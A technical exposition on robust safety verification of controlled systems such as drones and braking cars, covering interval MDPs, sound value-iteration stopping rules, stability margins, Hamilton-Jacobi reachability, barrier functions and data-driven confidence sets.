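Iyengar suggests comparing how fast the uncertain quantity changes with how soon the system returns to the same state. In road traffic, delays have had time to change before a driver returns to a junction, so it is reasonable to assume an opponent that can change them between visits. In a data network, the return to a node is so quick that conditions may well be the same as before.

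Against a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, the two opponents are often equally strong. Iyengar proved this for discounted rewards without a time limit. The opponent's best reply to such a policy is to use the same probabilities every time, so it gains nothing from being allowed to change them. In *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft prove a similar result for undiscounted totals, which include crash risks, under conditions that cover the usual kinds of set. The equivalence does not extend to policies that learn, because they can exploit a fixed model, as in the two-model example of the first section.

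With a deadline, the worst case can again depend on whether the opponent may change the probabilities over time. Suppose the opponent divides some probability between two kinds of damage. Quick damage causes a crash at the next step half the time and is otherwise harmless, while slow damage always causes a crash, but only after two steps. Slow damage is worse when plenty of time is left, but with one step left it comes too late to count. An opponent who may change the probabilities switches from slow to quick damage at the right moment. The recursion allows this switch, so it overstates the risk from an opponent who has to fix the probabilities in advance.

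Nilim and El Ghaoui accept this overstatement deliberately. Statistically accurate sets are easier to build for a process that doesn't change, but they thought the game against a fixed model was hard to solve. They therefore build the set assuming a fixed model and solve the game as if the model could change, which gives a conservative bound. With discounted costs, the gap between the fixed-model and changing-model answers shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows.

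### When to stop

With a time limit of T steps, the recursion ends after T rounds. Some specifications have no time limit, for example that a machine must never crash before it is retired. For these, the usual method, value iteration, repeats the same update until the values settle, so it needs a rule for when to stop.

Programs that run value iteration commonly stop when no value changes by more than a set threshold, say one in a million. If a machine crashes with probability one in ten million at each step, is safely retired with the same probability, and otherwise carries on, its lifetime crash risk is 50%, because the two endings are equally likely. Value iteration starts with an estimate of zero and raises it to one in ten million in the first round. That change is below the threshold, so the program stops and reports a risk of one in ten million. Stopping early makes the machine look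 safer than it is, because values that start from zero approach the true risk from below.

Iyengar's algorithm also stops when the changes are small, but its rule is valid because it discounts future rewards. If each step counts for 90% of the one before, every round cuts the remaining error by at least a tenth, so a small change guarantees that little error remains. A crash probability has no such discount, so a crash at step one million counts as much as one at step one.

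Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that current programs still use the unsafe stopping rule. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing probabilistic models, stops when its values barely change, so it can stop too early and give a wrong answer. They report the same kind of flaw in the software from *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), which runs the robust calculation in parallel to make it faster.

The remedy is to compute a second sequence that starts too high, with a risk of 1 for every state except those known to be permanently safe, and apply the same update. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes the result for ordinary MDPs as an anytime algorithm, because the true value always lies between the two sequences and the user can stop whenever the gap is small enough. For the machine above, the first round gives bounds of 0.0000001 and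 0.9999999, which show that the calculation has established almost nothing so far. In the robust version, nature's worst probabilities may differ between the two sequences, so *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) solves the sorting problem separately for each.

Closing the gap can take a long time. The machine needs about 23 million rounds to reduce it to one percentage point. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a general bound for models without choices. Let δ be the smallest transition probability, and let k be the length of the longest of the shortest paths from each state to a state whose value is already settled. After k × t rounds the gap is at most (1 − δᵏ)ᵗ. If δ is 0.01 and k is 5, δᵏ is one in ten billion, so every five rounds lower the bound by only one part in ten billion. Most models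 converge in far fewer rounds than such bounds allow.

*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) can make better use of the same information by tracking both the probability that the bad event has happened within k steps and the probability that the outcome is still undecided. For the machine, half of the cases decided in the first step are crashes, and an undecided machine is in the same state it started in, so one round is enough to show that the risk is 50%.

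Another approach is to guess an upper bound and check it. The guess is a table that gives each state a risk. The risk for a crash must be 1, and the risk for every other state must be at least the worst-case average of the risks at the next states. Such a table bounds the actual risk over any number of steps, because the bound holds for zero steps and each further step preserves it. For the machine, a guess of 0.5 passes this test and a guess of 0.4 fails. The check takes one pass through the table, so an independent checker can run it without trusting the program that produced the table. For the drone's detour, the table has 0 for the goal, 1 for a crash, 0.15 for trouble and 0.03425 for the start.

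Loops need special treatment because they can keep an upper bound from converging to the correct value. Meggendorfer and colleagues give an example in which a policy can move back and forth between two states for no reward, or leave and earn a reward of 1, so the correct value is 1. If the upper bound starts at 5 in both states, it stays there, because each state can move to the other, whose bound is also 5. The solution is to merge the two states into one and delete the moves between them.

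This works if all models in the set agree on which transitions are possible, because nature then cannot change the loops. The detour violates this condition because its crash probability may be exactly zero. This does no harm in a two-step flight, but in models with loops, nature might trap the system in part of a loop by removing a transition. For crash risks in such cases, Meggendorfer and colleagues offer either a fast method without a reliable stopping rule or a reliable one that may need exponentially more memory.

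### How large a model can be

A range for each probability defines a set of distributions with a finite number of corners, and earlier work turned the problem into an ordinary game in which nature picks a corner. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of next states, so listing them can be too slow for practical use. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid this by computing nature's choice directly, through sorting or a similar calculation.

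They compared their program with an earlier one on a standard test problem, crossing a frozen lake, with the aim of maximising the average reward per step. On the simpler version of a 15 × 15 grid, the earlier program took 136 seconds and theirs took less than one second. On a 100 × 100 grid, the earlier program did not finish within 15 minutes, while theirs took 6 seconds. They acknowledge that part of the difference may come from the programming languages and input formats.

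The comparison with PRISM shows how much computation the guarantee itself adds. Meggendorfer and colleagues computed both bounds until they were within one millionth of each other.

| Model | States | Two-sided bounds | PRISM, no guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| firewire | 46,878 | 78 s | 111 s |
| frozenlake | 22,500 | 52 s | 25 s |
| lake_swarm | 20,736 | 60 s | 68 s |
| brp | 217,155 | 88 s | 40 s |

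The new program, which guarantees its answers, took at most about twice as long as PRISM, and in two cases it was faster. PRISM's answers were correct on these models, but a user with only PRISM would have had no proof of that. The new program also solved some models with more than a million states in under a minute on an ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory.

Describing three quantities with 100 levels each takes a million states. A drone's position and velocity in three dimensions are six quantities, which would take a trillion states at the same resolution. The finite method therefore suits systems that have few states or that engineers can describe coarsely. Engineers can also use the resulting table of values to block dangerous actions during operation, as a later section describes.

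### Several decision makers

So far, the method has considered the worst case only over the transition probabilities. A drone that shares its airspace with other aircraft also depends on what their pilots decide, and probabilities may describe those decisions poorly. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends the method to models in which several decision makers act at the same time and the transition probabilities are known only as ranges.

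If two players have directly opposed aims, nature joins the second player's side. For each combination of actions, the algorithm finds nature's worst probabilities by the sorting method, then uses the resulting values to solve a small game between the two players. The players may have to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors, because neither sees the other's move in advance. As He and Parker prove, the value is the same whether nature moves before or after the players, so the program can solve nature's problem once per step. In their tests, these robust games took about as long to solve as games with exact probabilities.

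A safety engineer can use this version to treat the other aircraft as an opponent. If the drone's risk is acceptable under the other aircraft's worst behaviour and the worst probabilities in the set, the certificate does not depend on assumptions about the other pilot's intentions. However, it may be very conservative, since few pilots try to cause a collision.

He and Parker also treat players whose aims differ but do not directly conflict. They look for a pair of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium under every model in the set, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Such a pair may not exist, even if each model has an equilibrium. The algorithm lets nature choose the model that minimises the players' combined payoff, then discards candidates that fail to be equilibria under another model. The resulting values are a weaker basis for a safety claim, because they hold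 only if the other player keeps to the equilibrium strategy.

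## Guarantees for continuous motion: margins, reachable sets and barrier functions

A drone's position and velocity vary continuously, and a finite model that represents them in fine detail soon becomes too large to solve. So control engineers also derive guarantees directly from the equations of motion. These guarantees mostly depend on assumed physical bounds, like the wind limit in the first section.

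### Stability margins

The oldest guarantees of this kind concern stability. A feedback controller measures how far a system is from its target and applies a correction. This feedback loop is stable if deviations die away and unstable if the corrections make them grow, as when a driver oversteers one way and then the other. The *gain margin* is the range of factors by which the real system's response to a command can differ from the model's without making the loop unstable. The *phase margin* is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, measured in degrees of an oscillation cycle.

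By the 1970s, engineers knew that a standard design, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), has large margins. It minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort for a linear model. Its loop stays stable if the real response is more than half of what the model predicts, or if the lag grows by up to 60 degrees. Flight-control engineers still use this result. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares an LQR-based controller with a rival whose margins are just as large in the flight condition tested, but a theorem guarantees only the LQR margins in every other flight condition.

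The LQR requires the whole state, which sensors rarely measure. The linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller estimates the state from noisy measurements and feeds the estimate to the regulator. If the model is right, this controller minimizes the average value of the quadratic objective. But *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has no guaranteed margins.

Doyle's proof is an example with two state variables. Let m be the ratio of the real response to the modelled one, so that m = 1 if the model is exact. The loop can be stable only if

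1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df),

where f grows with the penalty on deviations and d with the assumed strength of the disturbances. If both are 10, m must lie between 0.92 and 1.01. If both are 100, it must lie between 0.990 and 1.0001. Engineers of the time often raised these two settings in the belief that this made a design less sensitive to errors.

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a version of the example in which the controller acts ten times a second. A response 0.07% stronger than modelled, or an extra lag of 0.07 degrees, destabilises the system. They then used a simple form of reinforcement learning to improve controllers step by step from 30,000 random starting points. To save time, they computed each controller's expected cost and the direction of improvement exactly from the model, whereas a learner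 without a model would estimate them from many runs. The best controller they found had an expected cost 8.3% above the optimum and was almost as fragile, with an upper gain limit of 1.011. A controller of this kind, trained on one robot, could become unstable on another from the same production line. Adding random disturbances during training improved the margins but somewhat reduced performance.

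Doyle's result helped motivate design methods that account for model error from the start. These methods cannot make every system robust, because some are not robust under any controller. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) show that fragility can also make a good controller hard to learn. They prove a lower bound on the excess cost of any linear controller learned from a fixed data set, whatever the learning algorithm. The bound is high when small errors in the model's parameters raise the cost steeply and the data contain little information about those parameters.

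A stable control loop can still be unsafe, because the drone may swing into the cliff before the oscillation dies away. Ruling out a collision requires a calculation that tracks the drone's position.

### Reachable sets

The *reachable set* contains all states a system can get to from given starting states under the allowed disturbances. To compute it forwards in time, an engineer supplies the starting states, the equations of motion, the controller and a bound on the disturbances. A program then finds a set that contains every state the system could be in a moment later, and repeats this until the end of the mission. The exact sets soon have complicated shapes, so the program covers them with simpler ones. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) lists several of these simpler shapes, including many-sided bodies called polytopes and zonotopes.

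The covering includes every state the system can reach, which keeps the method sound, but it may also include states the system cannot reach. If the sets contain no unsafe state, the system is safe for every disturbance within the bound. If they do contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach it. The extra states can build up from step to step until the sets are too large to prove safety.

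One can also start from the unsafe states and work backwards, without fixing a controller in advance. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, give the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The aim is to find every situation from which they could lose this separation despite the best possible control. The calculation treats the problem as a game between the controller and the disturbance:

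1. Choose a function g(x) that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones, such as the distance to the cliff.
2. Let V(τ, x) be the lowest value that g will reach within the next τ seconds if the controller tries to keep it high and the disturbance pushes it down. With no time left, V(0, x) = g(x).
3. Extend the time by a short step Δ. If f(x, u, d) is the rate at which the state changes under command u and disturbance d, then approximately

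**V(τ + Δ, x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(τ, x + f(x, u, d)Δ) }.**

4. Repeat until τ covers the whole period.

This is the continuous counterpart of robust dynamic programming. As Δ shrinks to zero, it becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which programs usually solve on a grid of states. Taking the minimum with g(x) at every step makes a failure count whenever it happens. Without this minimum, a drone whose computed path passed through the cliff and ended beyond it would count as safe.

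The order of the maximum and minimum lets the disturbance depend on the command the controller has just chosen. Bansal and colleagues explain that one of the possible winds will happen to be the worst for that command, even though the wind does not react to the controller.

The output is a map of the states in which V is positive, with a command for each state. From any of these states, the controller can avoid failure for the whole period by following the commands. The guarantee fails if the real disturbance exceeds its bound or the equations of motion are wrong. It can also fail near the boundary because of errors between grid points.

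### Barrier functions

A barrier function avoids computing the future. The engineer supplies a function h(x) that is zero or positive on a set of safe states, and requires every command to satisfy

**dh/dt ≥ −αh**

for some fixed α > 0. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

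In the robust version, the inequality must hold for the worst disturbance d in the allowed set D:

**min over d in D of dh/dt ≥ −αh.**

At each moment, the controller applies whichever permitted command is closest to the one it would otherwise have chosen. The method fails if no available command satisfies the inequality. For a car approaching an obstacle, for instance, the remaining gap would be a poor choice of h, because no amount of braking could satisfy the inequality at 20 m/s with the obstacle one metre away.

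### A car that has to stop

Suppose that a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. On a test track, its brakes slowed it by 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds. The engineers are prepared to rely only on a braking strength of at least 5 m/s² and a delay of at most 0.5 seconds. (The figures are illustrative.)

In the worst case, the car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before the brakes act and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m while they slow it down, so it needs 50 m. A suitable barrier function is the gap minus the distance needed:

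h = s − vτ − v²/(2 × 5).

Here s is the gap, v is the speed, and τ is the longest time that can still pass before the brakes act. This time is 0.5 seconds until the controller commands braking, then counts down to zero.

While the car cruises, h falls by 20 m every second. With α = 1 per second, cruising satisfies the inequality only while h is at least 20 m, so the controller must brake by the time the gap has shrunk to 70 m. With α = 10 per second, it can wait until the gap is 52 m, but no value of α allows it to wait until the gap is below 50 m.

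Once the controller has commanded full braking, h stops falling. During the delay, the gap and the term vτ both shrink by 20 m per second, so h stays constant. When the brakes then act with strength a, dh/dt = v(a/5 − 1), which is never negative if a is at least 5. The robust inequality therefore holds for every braking strength and delay in the set, and if the car keeps braking, it stops before the obstacle.

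| | Delay | Braking | Gap needed | h at a gap of 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 31 m | 9 m |
| Worst case in the set | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 50 m | −10 m |
| Ice | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 77 m | −37 m |

At a gap of 40 m, the car is safe in the nominal model, and a controller that relies on this model would keep cruising for almost another half-second. The robust calculation does not certify the car as safe, because with the worst brakes in the set it would hit the obstacle at 10 m/s even if it braked immediately. With brakes of 7 m/s² and a delay of 0.4 seconds, however, the car needs only about 37 m and stops in time.

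On ice, a car that starts braking at the certified 50 m hits the obstacle at almost 13 m/s. The proof is correct but covers only decelerations of at least 5 m/s², so it does not apply here. If the engineers included ice in the set, the car would always keep a gap of 77 m, about two and a half times what it needs on a dry road.

Finding h was easy here because one formula gives the stopping distance. Schoellig and colleagues note that finding h is generally difficult for nonlinear systems. The resulting set is also usually smaller than the largest safe set, which the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation approximates. If that calculation is feasible, its value function V can serve as the barrier.

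### Planning with a tube

A planner can also choose a path using a simple model without disturbances and keep enough clearance for the real system to stray from it. The region around the path that is guaranteed to contain the real system is called a *tube*. The planner needs a controller that steers the system back towards the path, and a bound on gusts and model errors.

Suppose the parcel drone's controller halves any deviation from the path each second, and gusts can add up to 1 m in the same time. If the drone starts on the path, it can be off by at most 1 m after one second, 1.5 m after two and 1.75 m after three. The bound approaches 2 m, because the controller would halve a 2 m deviation to 1 m and gusts could add 1 m back. The planner therefore treats the cliffs as 2 m closer on each side and looks for a path through the remaining space.

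The path also has to end in a state the drone can safely hold indefinitely, such as a hover over open ground. Otherwise the plan might be safe for ten seconds but end with the drone about to hit a wall. The controller flies the first part of the plan and then plans again. If it finds no new plan, it can safely follow the rest of the old one.

The planner outputs a path whose clearance is guaranteed as long as the gusts stay within their bound. If the gap in the cliffs is narrower than 4 m plus the drone's width, the planner finds no path through it, even if the drone would have got through on most days. Schoellig and colleagues point out that this approach avoids computing a large safe set in advance but requires more computation during the flight. This is usually a standard optimisation problem for linear systems, but it is much harder for nonlinear ones.

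Solving the Hamilton-Jacobi game can give the width of the tube. Bansal and colleagues describe FaSTrack, a method in which a planner uses simple dynamics and the game gives the largest possible distance between the real vehicle and its planned position. This bound accounts for wind and for planned turns that are too sharp for the vehicle to follow. In a demonstration, a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables tracked a path planned in three dimensions.

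### The cost of more state variables

The grids for the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation grow as fast as the finite models of the previous section. With 100 points per variable, five variables take ten billion points. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit at about five variables and exceeded this limit for systems that split into independent parts. Six variables in two independent groups of three need two grids of a million points instead of one grid of a trillion. Later methods allow the parts to share some variables, and Bansal and colleagues report exact results for quadrotor models with six and ten variables. When a system does not split cleanly, treating the influence of one part on another as a disturbance keeps the result sound but makes it more conservative.

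Another approach replaces the grid with a neural network that learns the value function. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) report accurate results on test problems with up to 80 state variables. But a learned value function has errors, and where it is too high, it may label an unsafe state as safe.

*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the network to err on the low side. It changes the equation by a margin ε and proves that the exact solution of the changed equation is never above the true value and at most ετ below it. A function that satisfies the changed equation everywhere also remains valid if the real dynamics differ from the modelled ones, as long as the difference affects the equation by no more than ε. On four systems with up to 13 state variables, the method missed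 fewer unsafe states and led to fewer collisions than two earlier learning methods.

But a trained network satisfies the equation only approximately. If its worst error over all states is δ, treating every state with a value of δT or less as unsafe restores the guarantee for a period T. Givens and colleagues acknowledge that a finite number of checks gives only a probabilistic estimate of that worst error. The network can handle more variables, but its certificate is therefore weaker than a bound proved for every state.

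### From continuous motion to an interval MDP

The methods so far treat disturbances as bounded and ignore how likely they are. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) combines probabilities with bounds by turning a continuous system into an interval MDP. Its example is a drone whose mass is between 0.75 and 1.25 kg, with no information about which values are more likely. The drone also experiences random noise. The noise distribution is unknown, but samples from it are available.

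Each region of positions and velocities becomes a state of the MDP, as in the turbulence experiment in the first section. Everything outside the mapped area becomes a single state that counts as failure. Each action aims at a target region and is available only if a 1 kg drone could reach that target in one step from every point of its current region.

The real drone misses the target because its mass is unknown and because of noise. For each noise sample, the program computes a box that contains the drone's next state for every mass in the range. If 600 of 1,000 boxes lie entirely inside a region and 750 at least touch it, the probability of landing there is roughly between 0.60 and 0.75. A statistical correction for the limited number of samples widens this range. Wider mass limits make the boxes larger, so more of them cross a region's border.

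The sorting method from the previous section then finds the policy with the best worst case. During flight, a small optimisation turns each action into a command that would steer a 1 kg drone to the target. At the chosen confidence level, the real probability of success is at least the computed bound for every mass in the range. The guarantee assumes linear dynamics and independent noise samples from an unchanging distribution. It covers the drone's state at each time step but not between steps.

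Badings and colleagues tested the effect of the unknown mass alone by setting the noise almost to zero. The drone's task was to reach a goal within 12 steps without exceeding a speed limit. At a mass of 0.75 kg, a controller that ignored the uncertainty fell short of its guaranteed probability of success from 6% of the starting states, while the robust controller met its guarantee from all of them. The calculation used 480 regions and took about three seconds.

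A second test modelled the heating of five rooms, using ten state variables. Analysing even two rooms together on the coarsest grid required more than the computer's 64 GB of memory. The team therefore analysed each room separately and treated heat from its neighbours as a bounded disturbance, which made the amount of computation proportional to the number of rooms. On the finest grid, allowing for uncertain radiator power raised the number of transitions from 52 million to 82 million and the computing time from five to eight minutes.

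### Barriers that learn the disturbance

A robust barrier with a wide set D keeps a vehicle far from obstacles even on calm days. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to shrink D while a drone is flying. A small neural network learns the difference between the motion predicted by the drone's model and the motion observed. Conformal prediction, a statistical method explained in the next section, turns the network's recent errors into a bound on its next error. The controller must then satisfy the barrier inequality for every disturbance within that bound of the network's estimate. The controller acts 100 times a second, while the error bound is updated ten times a second and the network is updated twice a second.

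The guarantee requires limits on how fast the true disturbance, the learned one and the trajectories can change. Pan and colleagues prove that if the predicted state is within q of the real one with probability at least 1 − δ/2, then the error in the learned disturbance is at most K/2 + (L + 2)q with probability at least 1 − δ. L is the limit on how fast the learned disturbance varies with the state, and K combines all the limits. Better predictions reduce q, but even perfect predictions leave a bound of K/2.

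The guaranteed probability applies to each prediction separately. In simulation, Pan and colleagues set it to 60%, because a higher value made the controller too cautious at the start. The controller makes 100 decisions a second, so a 60% guarantee for each one implies almost nothing about a flight of several minutes.

The simulated robot had to follow a circle that lay entirely inside a forbidden sphere, so the barrier was always needed. When the disturbance alternated between pulling the robot in and pushing it away, an older adaptive barrier let it into the sphere 42.5% of the time, even after careful tuning. The version of the new controller that estimates the disturbance from successive measurements had no violations in ten trials. It stayed 0.36 m from the sphere on average, compared with 1.59 m for the plain robust barrier it was meant to improve on. The version with the proved bound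 also had no violations but stayed 2.62 m away, so it was more conservative than the plain robust barrier.

Pan and colleagues then flew a 38-gram drone past two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind. The drone had to stay at least 1 m from the centre of each obstacle, and the target was 90% per prediction. They again used the version based on estimates from successive measurements, so its validity depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

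| Controller, average of five flights | Time spent too close | Average distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robust barrier | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Neural Barriers, four variants | 0.38% to 1.43% | 0.12 to 0.18 m |
| Older adaptive barrier, two variants | about 53% | 0.06 m |

With the learned barrier, the drone could fly closer to the obstacles than with the plain robust barrier, but it also crossed the limit more often. In the worst variant, it came about 12 cm too close. These breaches are compatible with a 90% target for each prediction, but an operator who needs the drone never to cross the limit could not accept them.

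## What data can guarantee about the set of possible models

So far the set of models has been given, for example a braking deceleration of at least 5 m/s² or a crash probability between 0.005 and 0.03. When engineers derive the set from data, the meaning of a 95% guarantee depends on what varies at random. This may be the data (as with the confidence level in the first section), the next environment (such as tomorrow's weather), or the next flight in familiar conditions.

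### One fixed environment

Suppose the drone always flies in the same kind of wind, so the outcomes of each action in each state have fixed but unknown probabilities. The operator has tried one state-action pair n times and knows how often each of its k possible outcomes occurred. The true probabilities should be close to these frequencies, and a confidence set specifies how close.

One way is to limit the total distance, which is the sum over all outcomes of the gap between observed frequency and true probability. Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003 that this distance reaches r with a probability of at most

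(2ᵏ − 2) e^(−nr²/2).

Analyses of learning algorithms, such as *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022), often use this bound. The factor 2ᵏ − 2 is the number of groups that contain some but not all of the outcomes. The total distance is large only if the observed frequency of at least one of these groups is far below its true probability, and the exponential term bounds the probability of this for each group.

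A certificate needs the confidence sets of all R state-action pairs to be right at the same time. If each set is wrong with a probability of at most δ/R, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most R times that, or δ. This step is the *union bound*, and it holds even if the errors are related. Setting Weissman's expression equal to δ/R and solving for r gives the radius

**r = √( (2/n) ln( (2ᵏ − 2)R/δ ) ).**

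With three outcomes (goal, trouble and crash), 10 pairs, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 trials of each pair, r is 0.119. Half of r can be added to the crash probability, so even if an action never led to a crash in its 1,000 trials, the set still allows a crash probability of up to 6%. An operator with the 3.5% limit from the earlier example could not certify this action.

A more direct method is to find the largest crash probability q compatible with no crash in 1,000 trials. At the same level, δ/R = 0.005, this q solves (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.005, so it is about 0.005. This is an exact binomial bound, the same calculation that gave 3/n for test flights. If the operator wants a lower and an upper limit for all three outcomes, dividing the level by six raises the bound only to 0.007. The distance bound would need about 142,000 trials of each pair to reach 0.005.

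The difference arises because the frequencies of rare events vary less. Over 1,000 trials, the frequency of an event with probability 0.5 typically differs from that probability by about 0.016, compared with 0.002 for an event with probability 0.005. The distance bound allows for the larger error in both cases. Hoeffding's inequality, which verification programs usually use to compute ranges for single probabilities, does the same and also gives 0.06 in this example.

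In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) compare confidence intervals and recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, the exact binomial method, for probabilities near 0 or 1, and a corrected Wilson interval for those near one half. They reject several popular intervals because these miss the true value too often for some probabilities. For example, the standard textbook interval is the observed frequency plus or minus about two standard errors. After 1,000 trials without a crash, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only zero and the model excludes the possibility of a crash.

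They also save data by using the structure of the model. If an action has only two outcomes, an interval for the probability of one also gives the interval for the other. If a policy can move among a group of states indefinitely and is certain to reach any of them, the exact probabilities inside the group do not affect the chance of eventually reaching a goal, so nobody needs to estimate them. Together, the better intervals and these savings reduced the number of samples needed by up to a factor of about 100.

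The distance bound is tighter than exact intervals when many outcomes are about equally likely. Suppose an action has 20 outcomes, each with an observed frequency of 5%, and half of them are dangerous. With the same 1,000 trials and confidence level, the distance bound allows the probability of a dangerous outcome to be as high as about 60%, compared with the observed 50%. Exact intervals allow about 70%, because they allow for all ten safe outcomes having been overcounted at once. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution* (2018) tightens the distance bound further by using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of discrepancy. An engineer can choose whichever set suits the problem, but has to choose before seeing the data or use another union bound, which makes the sets larger.

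Under the union bound, the radius grows slowly with R, because R appears inside a logarithm. With a million pairs instead of ten, the radius in the drone example rises only from 0.119 to 0.193. The main difficulty is collecting the data, since 1,000 trials of each of a million pairs add up to a billion trials. If earlier outcomes influence how often the operator tries a pair, the bound must also hold for every possible number of trials. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) ensures this with a further union bound over those numbers.

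Robust dynamic programming uses these sets to compute a worst-case risk for any policy. If a new policy often uses state-action pairs with few trials, the wide sets for those pairs make its certificate weaker but still valid.

### Dynamics that vary between runs

Batteries age and winds change between flights, so the transition probabilities may differ between runs. Mazumdar, Bujorianu and Wisniewski (2025), in *Data-Driven Robust Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, allow each run to have its own probabilities, provided that those of any two runs differ by no more than a known amount d. They measure the difference by the *Wasserstein distance*, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. They give every move length 1, so the Wasserstein distance is the least amount of probability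 that must be moved, which is half of Weissman's total distance.

The uncertainty set then combines two allowances:

1. Average the true probabilities over all the runs. Every single run is within d of this average.
2. The observed frequencies estimate the average with an error of at most ρ, which shrinks as the number of runs grows.
3. Each run's probabilities are therefore within d + ρ of the observed frequencies. The set is a ball of that radius, and the recursion for finite models finds the worst case in it.

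Mazumdar and colleagues give an example with ten ordinary states, two unsafe states and eight goal states. From any ordinary state, the system moves to an unsafe state with probability 0.3, to a goal state with probability 0.3, and otherwise to an ordinary state. If it hasn't reached an unsafe or goal state by the tenth and last step, that step takes it to one or the other with equal probability. Without variation between runs, the risk of reaching an unsafe state is 50%. With d = 0.2, a probability of 0.2 can shift from the goal states to the unsafe ones at every step, and the true worst-case risk is 83.3%. Mazumdar and colleagues computed a bound of about 93% from 100,000 samples per state and action. When they treated the observed frequencies as exact, they got 83.1% for one starting state. This is slightly below the true value, so a system could pass a safety threshold that it actually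 fails.

The proof has a gap because its union bound covers only the 20 possible next states for one current state at one time. The risk depends on ten ordinary states at ten times, and the estimates for all of them must be right together. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among these hundred cases raises the bound from 93% to about 96%. However, this bound is looser than necessary, because the proof bounds each of the 20 probabilities separately and adds up the errors. Weissman's bound uses an argument about groups of next states, which also works when the samples come from different distributions. That argument would give a bound of about 85% with all hundred cases covered.

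More runs shrink ρ but not d, and in this example d alone raises the risk from 50% to 83%. The engineer also cannot infer d from the frequencies, because each run contributes only one transition from a given state at a given time, so a mixture of very different runs can produce the same frequencies as one unchanging model. Estimating d requires another source, such as repeated trials within a single run or knowledge of the hardware.

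### Environments drawn at random

An operator may prefer to treat each day's conditions as a random draw from an unknown distribution and accept that the policy will do badly on rare days. Calafiore, Campi, Garatti and others have developed the *scenario approach* for this setting since the 2000s. In the simplest version, the operator fixes a policy, samples 300 days, and calculates the drone's probability of success under each day's conditions. L denotes the lowest of these 300 values.

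Let L be the worst value among the 300 sampled days. If at least one of those days comes from the worst fraction ε of all possible days, then L is no higher than that day's value, so at most a fraction ε of possible days are worse than L. This bound can fail only if none of the 300 days comes from that fraction, which happens with probability (1 − ε)³⁰⁰. Setting this probability to 0.01 gives an ε of about 1.5%. So with 99% confidence, the chance that the next day is worse than the worst sampled day is at most about 1.5%.

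The 99% refers to the draw of the 300-day sample, and the 1.5% to the draw of the next day once that sample is fixed. The calculation requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the size of the model, but it does not limit how bad the remaining days are, so the success probability on them could be zero.

One freak day can pull L down a long way. If the operator discards the k worst of N sampled days and uses the lowest remaining value instead, the bound for 99% confidence is the solution of

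Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) = 0.01, with i running from 0 to k.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i days out of N. For N = 300, discarding five days raises ε from 1.5% to 4.3%, but lets the operator promise a higher success probability on the other days.

The argument assumes that nobody used the 300 days to choose the policy, because a policy tuned to those days tends to perform better on them than on new ones. If an operator evaluates 100 policies on the same days and keeps the best, a union bound raises the bound from 1.5% to 3%. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) optimises the policy for the worst of the sampled environments and uses a theorem by Garatti and Campi to certify it from the same sample, so it needs no separate data.

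Rickard and colleagues keep each sampled environment whole and treat the problem as a game in which an opponent picks one of the samples. They point out that an interval MDP, built from the lowest and highest sampled value of each transition probability, would be very conservative because it would let opposite winds act on the same flight. Solving the game by listing every deterministic policy is feasible only in tiny models, since even four actions in ten states allow over a million policies. Their algorithm therefore starts from one randomised policy and repeatedly improves it against the samples on which it does worst.

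### When the sampled environments are also unknown

Rickard and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities of every sampled environment are known exactly. In practice, an operator who flies the drone on a windy day sees only a limited number of flights, not the probabilities themselves. Schnitzer and colleagues extended the scenario approach to this case, in which the probabilities are uncertain both for the next day and for each day already sampled.

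They sampled 600 environments, trained a policy on half of them, and kept the other 300 for verification. For each verification environment, they used simulated flights to build an interval MDP that contains the true model with at least 99.99% probability. They then calculated the policy's lowest success probability across all the models in that interval MDP. The certified figure is the lowest of these 300 results.

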